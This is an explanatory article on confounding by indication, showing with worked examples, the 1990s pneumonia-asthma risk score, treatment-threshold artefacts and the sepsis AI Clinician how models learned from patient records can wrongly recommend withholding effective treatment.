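# Confounding by indication in treatment policies learned from patient records

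## How a helpful treatment can look harmful in patient records

Confounding by indication is a bias that arises when the reason for giving a treatment, usually severity of illness, also affects the outcome. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who die more often, so in ordinary hospital records a treatment that saves lives can be associated with a higher death rate. Epidemiologists have long known about this bias in drug studies. It can now also affect programs that researchers train on records of past care to recommend treatments. A program that treats the association as the treatment's effect will recommend withholding a treatment that works.

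The distortion can be large enough to reverse the sign of an estimated effect. StatsChat's *Confounding by indication* (2013), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, describes a Seattle study in which elderly people on blood-pressure medication were about 20% more likely to have a heart attack than those not taking it. Randomised trials show that the same drugs cut heart attacks by about 20%. A textbook chapter from UCSF describes a similar reversal for diuretics in people with both diabetes and high blood pressure. Patients on diuretics died more often of cardiovascular disease because doctors had prescribed the drugs to those whose disease was worse, and later trials found that diuretics lowered cardiovascular mortality.

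A treatment can look harmful in patient records even when a trial finds no effect on survival. Digoxin, an old heart-failure drug, left mortality unchanged in its only large randomised trial and reduced hospital admissions for heart failure, yet more recent observational studies reported more deaths among its users. The NHS's *Digoxin-mortality: randomized vs observational comparison in the DIG trial* summarises an analysis of that trial's participants, which compared those already taking digoxin when they joined with those who were not. The two groups differed markedly in prognosis, as one would expect if doctors add digoxin when a patient is getting worse.

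A helpful treatment can look harmful even when all the patients compared have the same diagnosis. Grobbee and Hoes (1997) explain in *Confounding and indication for treatment in evaluation of drug treatment for hypertension* that if a sensible doctor gives a drug to only one of two patients who both seem to need it, that patient probably needed it more. Comparing only patients who share a diagnosis therefore reduces the difference between the treated and untreated groups but doesn't eliminate it. Grobbee and Hoes included "Do not accept chemotherapy because you will die of cancer" in their mock advice to readers of such comparisons.

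### The term and its opposite

An indication is the clinical reason for giving a treatment. In *Assessment and control for confounding by indication in observational studies*, Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues (1999) describe confounding by indication as a bias in which the drug is a marker for a condition that both triggers the prescription and raises the risk of the outcome under study.

Epidemiologists often trace the phrase "confounding by indication" to Olli Miettinen, who argued in 1983 that studies of a drug's intended effects need randomisation because the indication is usually too subtle to measure. But Greenland and Neutra had already used it in the abstract of their 1980 paper, *Control of confounding in the assessment of medical technology*. In 1999, Salas and colleagues described how differently the term was used in pharmacoepidemiology, the study of drug effects in whole populations.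 Some researchers have used it for confounding of any kind, or for the separate problem of a drug that seems to cause a disease because it was prescribed for the disease's first symptoms. The term is still common. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, a scoping review, examined 117 articles, of which 38 mentioned confounding by indication, more than mentioned any other subtype of confounding.

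Confounding by contraindication instead makes a treatment look better than it is. A contraindication is a reason not to give a treatment. Doctors avoid giving aspirin to people who have had a stomach bleed, so the people not taking aspirin include many of those most likely to bleed again, and aspirin looks safer than it is. Similarly, doctors are less likely to start preventive drugs in frail patients near the end of life. The patients who do get these drugs are healthier to begin with, so the drugs look more effective than they are. A single set of records can contain both this bias and confounding by indication, for different treatments or for different outcomes of one treatment.

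How much confounding by indication matters depends on the outcome being studied. Severe infection does not make a person more likely to be allergic to penicillin, so this bias has little effect on a study of penicillin allergy. It can badly distort a study of whether penicillin prevents death from infection, because doctors prescribe the drug to patients whose infections put them at risk of dying. Programs that learn treatment rules are usually exposed to the bias because they aim to improve the outcome the treatment is for, such as survival.

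The indication is also hard to record. According to *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for reporting drug studies, the choice of treatment depends on the prognosis an individual clinician expects for an individual patient. Some of the basis for that expectation is recorded as blood pressures and laboratory values. The rest is unrecorded severity, meaning signs of how ill a patient is that the clinician acted on but the data set does not contain.

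### Effects, policies and the assumptions behind them

A confounder is a factor that influences both which treatment a patient gets and how the patient fares. Severity is the confounder in most of what follows. Statisticians define exactly what it distorts by comparing the outcomes that could have happened under different treatments. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, base their account of confounding on this counterfactual model. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, use the same model to set out the problem of learning treatment rules, and the notation here is theirs.

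Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y¹, the outcome with the treatment, and Y⁰, the outcome without it. The record contains only the outcome under the treatment T the patient actually had (T = 1 for treated, T = 0 for untreated). The average treatment effect is E[Y¹ − Y⁰], where E stands for the average over all patients. It is the difference in average outcome between treating everybody and treating nobody. If Y counts deaths, a negative effect means the treatment reduces deaths.

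A treatment policy, π, is a rule that maps what is known about a patient, X, to a treatment. It can be as simple as "treat everyone" or as complex as a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The policy value, V(π), is the average outcome patients would have if everyone were treated according to the policy. The clinicians' policy is the pattern of decisions that produced the records, and it is the only policy whose value an analyst can get directly by averaging the recorded outcomes.

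For every other policy, the analyst needs outcomes that nobody observed and must rely on assumptions to estimate them. No hidden confounding, also called ignorability, means that among patients alike in the recorded variables, treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under each option. In symbols, Y¹ and Y⁰ are independent of T given X. Overlap means that patients of every recorded kind had some chance of receiving each treatment compared. The propensity score, e(x), is the probability that a patient with recorded features x receives the treatment, so with two options overlap requires e(x) to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Gutman and colleagues add two background conditions: one patient's treatment does not change another's outcome, and "the treatment" means the same thing each time doctors give it.

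An analyst can check overlap, at least roughly, by counting, but no test on the data can establish that there is no hidden confounding, as Gutman and colleagues stress. Vandenbroucke argues more broadly in *The history of confounding* that reasoning about confounding comes almost entirely before the data, and that the investigator has to impose it on them. That reasoning requires someone who knows how doctors on the ward choose treatments.

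### One thousand patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with some acute illness. Of these, 400 are severe cases and 600 mild. Without treatment a severe patient has a 50% risk of death and with it 40%. For a mild patient the figures are 10% and 5%. The treatment helps everyone, then, and helps the severe patients more. Doctors, who can see who is severe, treat 320 of the 400 severe patients and 60 of the 600 mild ones. If deaths fall exactly in line with the risks, the records look like this:

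| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 320 | 128 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Mild | 60 | 3 (5%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| All | 380 | 131 (34.5%) | 620 | 94 (15.2%) |

The first two rows each show a benefit from treatment. In the bottom row, the only one available if the data set doesn't record severity, treated patients die at more than twice the rate of untreated ones. This is because 84% of treated patients are severe cases, compared with 13% of untreated patients.

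The true average effect is the difference in death rates between treating all 1,000 patients and treating none of them. If nobody were treated, 200 severe and 60 mild patients would die, or 26.0%. If everybody were treated, 160 severe and 30 mild patients would die, or 19.0%. Treatment therefore lowers the death rate by 7 percentage points, but in the naive comparison it appears to raise it by 19.3.

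The 19.3 points combine the groups' difference in underlying risk with the effect of treatment. Without treatment, 166 of the 380 treated patients would have died, or 43.7%. Treatment reduced that to 34.5%, a gain of 9.2 points (more than 7, because this group is mostly severe and severe patients gain more). Of the 620 patients whom doctors chose not to treat, only 15.2% died. The two groups' death rates would therefore have differed by 28.5 points even if nobody had been treated. That difference is the whole bias, and subtracting the 9.2-point gain from it leaves 19.3.

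If the records include severity, an analyst can correct for it by comparing treated and untreated patients of the same severity, or by weighting patients so that the two groups have the same mix of severity. Both methods work in this example because the comparison within each row is fair by construction and there is overlap: doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, so each row has both treated and untreated patients. If severity is missing, an analyst can't detect the problem from the bottom row.

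### From a wrong comparison to a wrong rule

A program that learns a policy from these records without the severity column cannot tell the patients apart, so it can only choose between treating everyone and treating no one. The death rate is 34.5% among treated patients and 15.2% among untreated patients, so the program selects "never treat" and predicts a death rate of 15.2%. If a hospital adopted this policy, 26.0% of its patients would die, up from 22.5% under its doctors' decisions.

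*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a non-numerical example of sick and healthy patients. It also notes that researchers have encountered the problem in practice, with "zero-drug" policies for sepsis scoring well against current care.

The obvious way to evaluate the "never treat" policy would not catch this mistake before the policy is used on patients. It averages the outcomes of patients whose actual care matched the policy. Those are the 620 untreated patients, whose death rate is 15.2%. This repeats the comparison that produced the policy, so it leads to the same wrong conclusion.

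| Policy | Naive estimate of deaths | True deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 15.2% | 26.0% |
| Clinicians' policy | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Treat everyone | 34.5% | 19.0% |

The naive column ranks the policies in the reverse of their true order. Setting aside half the patients as a test set would not help, because the same doctors made the decisions in both halves. The naive method estimates the average of Y⁰ among patients whom doctors left untreated, but the policy value depends on the average among all patients, including the 380 whose death rate without treatment would have been 43.7%.

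More data makes the wrong answer look more certain. With 1,000 patients, a standard 95% confidence interval for the naive difference runs from about 14 to 25 points of apparent harm. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, it runs from 18.8 to 19.9. The interval narrows around 19.3 even though the treatment actually has a 7-point benefit. More generally, Gutman and colleagues distinguish statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, from causal uncertainty, which comes from unmeasured confounders and doesn't shrink with more data.

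Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, measured this effect in many simulated studies of patients on mechanical ventilation. Patients at higher risk of death were more likely to receive a hypothetical treatment. In the high-confounding scenario, patients at the 10th percentile of risk received it 15% of the time and those at the 90th percentile 85% of the time, similar to the doctors' choices in the example above. The treatment actually multiplied the odds of death by 0.6, but without adjustment it appeared to multiply them by 1.6. Even in the low-confounding scenario, where those shares were 30% and 60%, the odds ratio was 1.0, so the treatment appeared to have no effect.

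Sjoding and colleagues then simulated a treatment with no effect on mortality and let the simulated investigators adjust for severity with scores of varying quality. They graded each score by the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With a score graded 0.70, about half of the studies with 1,000 patients reported statistically significant harm under low confounding, and nearly 90% did under high confounding. In studies of 10,000 patients, the rate of false findings rose rapidly to 100% as the score worsened. A score graded 0.76 generally protected against the error in this population, but in another, where most patients had a low risk and a few a very high one, large studies with high confounding needed 0.85. These thresholds are specific to the simulation and should not be applied to real patients. The more general lesson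 is that when the severity score is mediocre, a larger data set makes a false but statistically significant finding more likely.

A model can predict patient records well and still be misled by confounding. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates an intensive-care unit in which an unrecorded risk level affects both treatment and outcome, so high-risk patients get aggressive treatment more often than low-risk patients with the same recorded state. A model that ignored the hidden risk level predicted the next step of the stored data well. But when it was run forward over several steps, its errors grew quickly and stayed large, a problem that a check of one-step predictions alone would have missed.

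Evidence from real registries is less clear-cut because nobody knows how well each policy would truly perform. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) applied offline reinforcement learning to the choice of clot-preventing drugs, using the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. This method learns a policy for a sequence of decisions from stored records, without trying actions on patients. It scores each patient's course with a numerical reward, based here mainly on disability three months later. The learned policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0069 on this scale (p = 0.048), and by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) once the reward included a penalty for early deterioration. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that a model could predict from the patient's baseline condition, the gain fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.291).

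Rhee attributes the lost gain to differences in severity that had been mistaken for a benefit of the policy. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Subtracting a quantity fixed before treatment cannot change the true difference between two given policies on the same patients, so a fall in the estimate suggests that the evaluation had not fully adjusted for baseline severity, even though the registry recorded it. However, the revised reward also dropped a separate penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, and either change could have affected the result. Rhee, the sole author and a company employee, presents the subtraction as a stress test and does not claim that it recovers the causal effect. The safer conclusion is that the original improvement was small and fragile, even though many readers would have accepted its p-value.

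The same problem can arise when people derive treatment rules without a computer. Merlo and colleagues studied men born in 1914 and found that those on blood-pressure treatment whose diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings) was under 90 mm Hg had almost four times the heart attack risk of the rest of the population, even after adjustment for several confounders. They concluded that treatment should not bring diastolic pressure below 90. Grobbee and Hoes objected that, among treated men, the difference in risk between those with low and higher pressure was far from statistically significant. They suggested that stiff, diseased arteries both lower the diastolic reading and cause heart attacks. They also pointed to a trial in older people in which treatment lowered average diastolic pressure from 77 to 68 while cardiac deaths fell. Grobbee and Hoes worried that doctors who followed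 the rule might stop treatment, and that their patients might then have the strokes and heart attacks the drugs had been preventing.

### A harmful treatment or a protective illness

In the thousand-patient example, the treatment wrongly looks harmful because doctors gave it to people who were already in danger. A policy learned from such data withholds or withdraws care.

A risk factor can also look protective because patients who have it get more care. For example, a condition might double the untreated risk of death from 10% to 20%. If doctors respond by treating every patient who has it, and this lowers their risk to 8%, while patients without the condition go untreated and die at a rate of 10%, the condition will be associated with a lower death rate in the records. In the best-known real case, asthma appeared in hospital data to lower the risk of dying from pneumonia.

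The thousand patients show a milder version. Severe cases die at a rate of 42% under the doctors' care, compared with 50% if untreated, so a risk score fitted to the records understates their untreated risk by 8 percentage points. The score would still rank severe cases above mild ones. The ranking reverses only when the extra care more than offsets the extra risk.

A risk factor that looks protective is in one way harder to spot, because the prediction is correct. Patients with the condition in the first example die at a rate of 8%, and will continue to as long as doctors keep treating them. If a hospital used that rate to decide who could safely go without treatment, 20% of the patients with the condition who were left untreated would die.

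## Asthma and pneumonia: a risk score that would have sent the wrong patients home

The asthma case comes from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers wanted to identify patients with pneumonia who could safely recover at home, which costs far less than a hospital stay and is usually more comfortable. They planned to build a model that estimated each patient's risk from information available on arrival, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics.

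Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adult inpatients with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The records held 46 facts about each patient, including age, other diseases, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, about 11% of whom died. Among the 30% of patients that each model ranked as safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The differences between models were so small that a future study would need at least 27,000 patients, and for some pairs over two million, to confirm them.

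The project also had a smaller database that included patients treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used it to train 11 models on 1,601 patients and test them on 686. The models predicted a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later applied newer methods to the 14,199 inpatients. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not. The two columns cover different outcomes and different patients, so figures are comparable only within a column.

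| Model | Death, 14,199 inpatients (Caruana and colleagues) | Dire outcome, 2,287 patients (Cooper and colleagues, 2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | |
| Additive model | 0.854 | |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | |
| Rule learner | | 0.851 |
| Standard neural network | | 0.854 |
| Multitask neural network | | 0.863 |

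### The rule and the decision

Caruana and colleagues report that the rule learner produced "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)" from one of the two databases, meaning that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than patients in general. They explain that hospitals usually put patients with asthma straight into intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their risk fell below the average. A model trained on these outcomes would rate them as good candidates for home treatment, where they would not get that care.

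The researchers had hoped to test a model in a clinical trial, and the neural network was the most accurate candidate. They assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew of ways to correct that pattern, but they couldn't inspect the network to see what else it had learned. It might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

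Choosing logistic regression over the neural network sacrificed less accuracy than it first appears. Caruana and colleagues contrast an AUC of 0.86 for the network with 0.77 for logistic regression. But in the 2005 paper, logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients and fell to 0.774 only when trained on the full 1,601. Cooper and colleagues thought the drop might come from the way they selected variables. The rule learner's 0.851 was not significantly different from the network's 0.863. Caruana and colleagues also report that the network's advantage over logistic regression was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 inpatients.

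The asthma rule is poorly documented in the project's own papers. For the rule learner, Caruana and colleagues cite *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). It gives examples of other rules, such as one that assigns low risk to patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood, but does not mention the asthma rule. The two papers by Cooper and colleagues, both co-written by Caruana, do not mention it either. In the 2005 study, the rule learner, the logistic regression and a Bayesian model that selected its own variables all left asthma out, although the database recorded it. This is only weak evidence against the pattern, because the study was much smaller and counted some admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes, which would tend to hide any protection that intensive care gave.

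### The pattern in an additive model

The better evidence is in the 2015 paper, which found the asthma pattern again in the 14,199 inpatients. Caruana and colleagues used a generalised additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one variable, and each fⱼₖ covers a pair of variables that act together, such as age and cancer. The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The pneumonia model had 46 single-variable terms and 10 pairs. An expert can plot every term and see how it changes the prediction, which is impossible with the hundreds of interacting weights in the 1990s neural network.

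The asthma term was below zero, so the model lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. The paper shows the size of the effect only in a graph, whose vertical axis stops at −0.4. If the graph cuts nothing off, asthma lowered the predicted odds of death by at most about a third. For a patient at the average risk of 11%, that reduction would lower the risk to about 7.5%.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get earlier and more care, but recommended further investigation before anyone edited the terms. Caruana's later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), added heart disease and obstructed airways to the list. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a meeting abstract for the American Association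 for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers therefore had no warning of those patterns when they rejected the neural network, and their worry about unseen problems seems to have been justified.

These terms are harder to interpret than they look on the graphs. The variable called "history of chest pain" in the 2015 paper appears in the 1997 list of variables as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. This pain may bring people to hospital sooner or mark a different kind of infection, and neither explanation has much to do with the care of heart patients.

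The database also includes a count of how many of ten listed diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. Asthma therefore affects the prediction both through its own term and by raising the count by one. Because all ten diseases have their own terms, subtracting a fixed amount from each term and adding it to the count's curve for every disease counted would leave every prediction unchanged. This means the asthma term has no unique value. The count's curve rises slowly between one disease and three, so asthma's full effect on the prediction is probably less protective than the effect shown in its own graph.

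### From a prediction to an admission decision

A score that predicts deaths accurately can still be the wrong guide to admission. As before, T = 1 means admission to hospital, and Y¹ and Y⁰ record whether the patient would die if admitted or if sent home. A model trained on inpatients estimates the average of Y¹ among admitted patients with features x. To judge whether it is safe to send a patient home, a doctor needs the average of Y⁰ for patients with those features. Inpatient records contain no observations of Y⁰, so there is no overlap and adjustment cannot supply the missing risk.

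Even a modest error in the score can change decisions, because the cut-off for home treatment is low. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. Suppose a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 1%, and a patient with asthma has other features that imply a risk of 1.4%. If the score lowered the odds of death by a third for asthma, the predicted risk would fall to about 0.9% and the hospital would send the patient home.

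According to Caruana, the model would suit a health insurer, which needs to forecast what will happen to patients under the care they actually get, but it would need repair before a doctor used it to choose that care.

The original researchers knew about this problem. Ambrosino and colleagues said that a model for selecting outpatients should learn from both inpatients and outpatients, but that theirs had learned to predict death in hospital. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated the necessary assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption could fail for patients with asthma, because their low risk may depend on the hospital care.

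The second database did include patients treated at home, but the 2005 analysis made a similar assumption. Doctors had treated 280 of the 686 test patients at home, and five of those 280 (1.8%) had dire outcomes. At the chosen cut-off, the neural network would have sent 394 patients home, of whom five (1.3%) had dire outcomes. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, and Cooper and colleagues estimated that the reduction in admissions could save about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments.

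The 1.3% figure combines two groups. Of the 394 patients, 262 had stayed at home, and the published counts imply that two of them had dire outcomes. The other 132 had been in hospital, and three of them still had dire outcomes. Nobody knows how those 132 would have fared at home. With three more dire outcomes among them, the rate for all 394 would have been 2.0%, slightly above the doctors' 1.8%.

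Cooper and colleagues stated that they were assuming the outcomes would stay the same, and called the analysis preliminary. They argued that the assumption was reasonable for patients at such low risk, and cited a controlled trial of 1,743 patients in which giving doctors a mortality score reduced the use of hospital resources without apparent harm. That result is encouraging, but the trial tested the score together with the doctors' judgement, and a doctor can still admit a patient with bad asthma who has a low score.

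### Other explanations for the asthma effect

Caruana and colleagues present the intensive-care explanation as fact, but give no figures for how often patients with asthma went to intensive care and cite no study of it. Their claim that such patients would have a much higher risk outside hospital is medically plausible, but a database of inpatients can't confirm it. The smaller database recorded place of care, reasons for intensive care and length of stay, so the researchers could have checked part of the explanation, but neither of the papers by Cooper and colleagues reports those figures separately for patients with asthma.

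In the slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) later added a second explanation, that people with a history of asthma often seek care sooner. Someone who watches their breathing may notice pneumonia early and arrive while the infection is still easy to treat. If early arrival accounts for most of the effect, the low risk reflects a less advanced illness, and home treatment with antibiotics might be less dangerous than the intensive-care explanation implies.

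Doctors may also have a lower threshold for admitting patients with asthma, which could make asthma look protective even if it had no effect on survival. Suppose 1,000 people with asthma and 1,000 without it get pneumonia. In each group, half have a mild case with a 2% risk of death and half have a severe case with a 16% risk, wherever they are treated. Doctors admit every severe case, but they admit 80% of the mild cases with asthma and only 20% of the mild cases without it. Among inpatients, 88 of 900 with asthma die (9.8%), compared with 82 of 600 without it (13.7%). The death rate is lower with asthma because a larger share of those inpatients have mild cases. Adjusting for severity removes this difference only to the extent that the records include the signs of severity the doctors saw.

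The way hospitals recorded asthma might also contribute. Cooper and colleagues explain that the large database did not distinguish between a normal finding and one missing from the medical record. A patient too ill to describe their medical history might therefore appear not to have asthma. If this happened often, the group "without asthma" would include some very sick people with unrecorded asthma.

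The published evidence doesn't settle which of these explanations is right, and several could be true at once. It supports only the claim that asthma was associated with lower mortality among these inpatients. The pattern appeared with two methods, but the records overlapped, so this is weaker evidence than finding it in two independent groups of patients. Under any of these explanations, the score does not estimate what would happen to a patient with asthma who was sent home.

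### What each repair leaves wrong

The simplest repair is to delete asthma from the model. In an additive model, an analyst can set the asthma term to zero without changing the others. Patients with asthma then get the same score as otherwise similar patients without it. Asthma no longer appears protective, but the score still understates these patients' risk if asthma makes home treatment more dangerous.

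Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model is worse, because correlated variables such as wheezing, chronic lung disease and the disease count can pick up its effect. Suppose asthma has a term of −0.4, and that half of wheezing patients have asthma compared with 5% of the others. In a simple linear approximation, deleting asthma shifts the term for wheezing by −0.4 × 0.45, or −0.18. The predicted odds of death then fall by about a sixth for every wheezing patient, including those who have never had asthma. The error is smaller for each patient, but it affects more people and is harder to recognise. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves can change when someone adds or removes a variable and retrains the model.

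Caruana and colleagues mention two further options for the neural network. One is to leave patients with asthma out of the training data, but the network would then have to predict their risk from what happened to everyone else. The other is to relabel every patient with asthma as having died. That would raise the predicted risk, but, as the researchers note, it confuses receiving intensive care with dying.

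Experts can also redraw a curve by hand so that asthma raises the score. This moves the prediction in the direction doctors expect, but the inpatient records don't show how far to move it. Adding the same amount for every patient with asthma would also ignore the difference between someone who had mild asthma as a child and someone who recently needed a ventilator. The usual accuracy test can't guide the edit either, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. As Caruana points out, a model scores well on the test set for predicting that asthma lowers risk. A correct repair could therefore lower the measured accuracy.

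Editing the asthma term also leaves the other curves unchanged. If hospitals give more aggressive treatment to patients with very fast breathing or very low blood pressure, the curves for breathing rate and blood pressure also understate the danger of going untreated. Their direction looks right, as it did for the severe cases in the thousand-patient example, so nobody has an obvious reason to correct them.

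A model that includes the place of treatment along with the patient's features comes closer to the real question. An analyst could use it to calculate each patient's risk of death with the place set to "home". Cooper and colleagues planned to build such models once they had data on outpatients. The method needs overlap, meaning similar patients treated in each place, which the large database lacks. It also assumes there is no hidden confounding, but doctors send patients home partly because they look well in ways that the records may not show. Only five of the 280 test patients treated at home had dire outcomes, so any estimate for those with asthma would have been very uncertain.

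If the model included a variable for intensive care, confounding by indication would probably make that care look harmful. Intensive care can also begin after the admission decision, so the variable's value isn't available when the doctor decides.

### Jumps at treatment thresholds

The asthma pattern stood out because it had an unexpected sign. Additive models can also reveal effects of care through the shape of a risk curve. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds*, looked for such shapes in four data sets and described two kinds. In one, the risk of death jumps near a round number that doctors use as a cut-off for treatment. In the other, the risk falls where the illness is worse, because the sickest patients get more aggressive care. They report that both distortions weakened over decades as clinical practice improved, but did not disappear.

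Suppose that the untreated risk of death is 12% at a blood-test reading of 40 and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each unit. Doctors treat everyone above 40, and treatment cuts the risk by a quarter. A patient with a reading of 39 then has a recorded risk of 11.8%, while one with a reading of 41 has a recorded risk of 9.2%. Treated patients have a lower recorded risk than the patient at 39 until their readings reach about 59. A policy that withheld treatment from patients with a low recorded risk would therefore withhold it from people whose risk was low because they were treated.

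The later version of the study, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), applies this reasoning to the same 1989 pneumonia database. Its additive models were about as accurate as neural networks and boosted trees. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, has a sudden jump and reverses direction. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the untreated risk probably rises smoothly with urea, so a jump suggests that doctors treated patients differently on either side of it.

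This is a good reason to investigate, but a jump alone doesn't identify the treatment or show that treatment caused it. The database stores hospitals' normal urea readings as zero, along with missing ones, and in the 1997 paper, the upper end of the normal range is about 29. A sudden change near that value might come from how the database stored the results. Caruana and colleagues found a clear case of this with heart rate, where the database stored all values between 40 and 120 as zero.

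Other jumps have several possible causes. In the 2015 model, the risk of death rose suddenly at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might have changed people's insurance or activity around the first age, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They also thought the second jump could be an artefact of the model. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need treatment records from each side of the jump and evidence that the two groups of patients were otherwise alike.

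Experts who inspect a model's risk curves can miss some effects of care. If doctors increase treatment gradually as patients get sicker, the risk curve becomes flatter but still rises smoothly, as expected, so an expert would see nothing wrong. If a sign of severity was never recorded, there is no curve for it to inspect. Experts can also make the opposite mistake and remove a real protective effect because it surprises them.

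Larger models are even harder to inspect. The second model in the 2015 paper predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features of each patient. In the paper, Caruana and colleagues showed the six most important terms for each of three patients and did not try to examine the full model. They also noticed that people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year had a lower risk of readmission. Many were dialysis patients who came to the hospital once or twice a week, so the low risk again seems to have depended on regular care.

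## How policies learned from intensive-care records come to withhold treatment

The pneumonia models predicted who would die and left the choice of treatment to doctors. In intensive care, researchers have also trained programs to choose treatments several times a day for as long as a patient is seriously ill. They use offline reinforcement learning, as Rhee did with the stroke registry. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis that researchers at Imperial College London and in the United States published in 2018.

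Sepsis is an infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. It often lowers blood pressure, which doctors raise with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Both low blood pressure and too much fluid can damage organs. Doctors disagree about how much of each treatment to give and when, so they treat similar patients differently. A learning program needs this variation because it can compare only treatments that doctors gave.

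### How a death lowers the value of a treatment

The AI Clinician was developed from 17,083 admissions to the intensive-care units of a Boston teaching hospital, four-fifths of them used for training. Its developers cut up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and blood tests. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values, called states. The developers divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, including none, which gave 25 possible treatments at every step. The reward at the end of the recorded course was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

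For each state s and treatment a, the developers counted how often patients moved to each possible next state s′ and turned the counts into probabilities, T(s′ | s, a). The value of a treatment in a state is then:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum is over all next states, and the maximum is over the treatments a′ available in each. R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, which is zero until the course ends. The discount γ is 0.99, so later rewards count slightly less. In every state, the learned policy chooses the treatment with the highest Q. As a precaution, the developers ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which kept the policy from choosing treatments doctors had hardly ever used.

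These values are right only if patients in the same state who got different treatments were otherwise alike. Suppose instead that the thousand patients from the first worked example all fall into one state, because the clustering does not separate severe from mild cases. The only decision is whether to treat, and each patient then lives or dies. A choice followed by a death rate of d has a value of 100 − 200d. Of the 380 treated patients, 131 died, so treatment gets a value of 31. Of the 620 untreated patients, 94 died, so no treatment gets a value of 70.

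Every death after treatment lowers the treatment's average. One more death in place of a survival would lower it by another half a point, even if that patient was already dying when treatment began. The program applies the lower value to every patient in the state, including the mild cases. The true values are 62 for treating everyone and 48 for treating no one, but the program estimates them as 31 and 70, so it withholds treatment.

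The error can then spread to earlier decisions. Suppose that at the previous step doctors can either treat early, after which 17.5% of patients die, or wait, after which patients enter the mixed state. Ignoring the small discount, early treatment is worth 65, while waiting is worth at most 62, the value of treating everyone in the mixed state. But the program values the mixed state at 70, because it estimates that only 15.2% of patients there would die without treatment. It therefore wrongly recommends waiting, even though that step has no confounding of its own. It then recommends no treatment in the mixed state, and 26% of the patients die.

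### The dispute over the zero-drug policy

The developers tested the finished policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' policy. It recommended less fluid than clinicians had given and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate.

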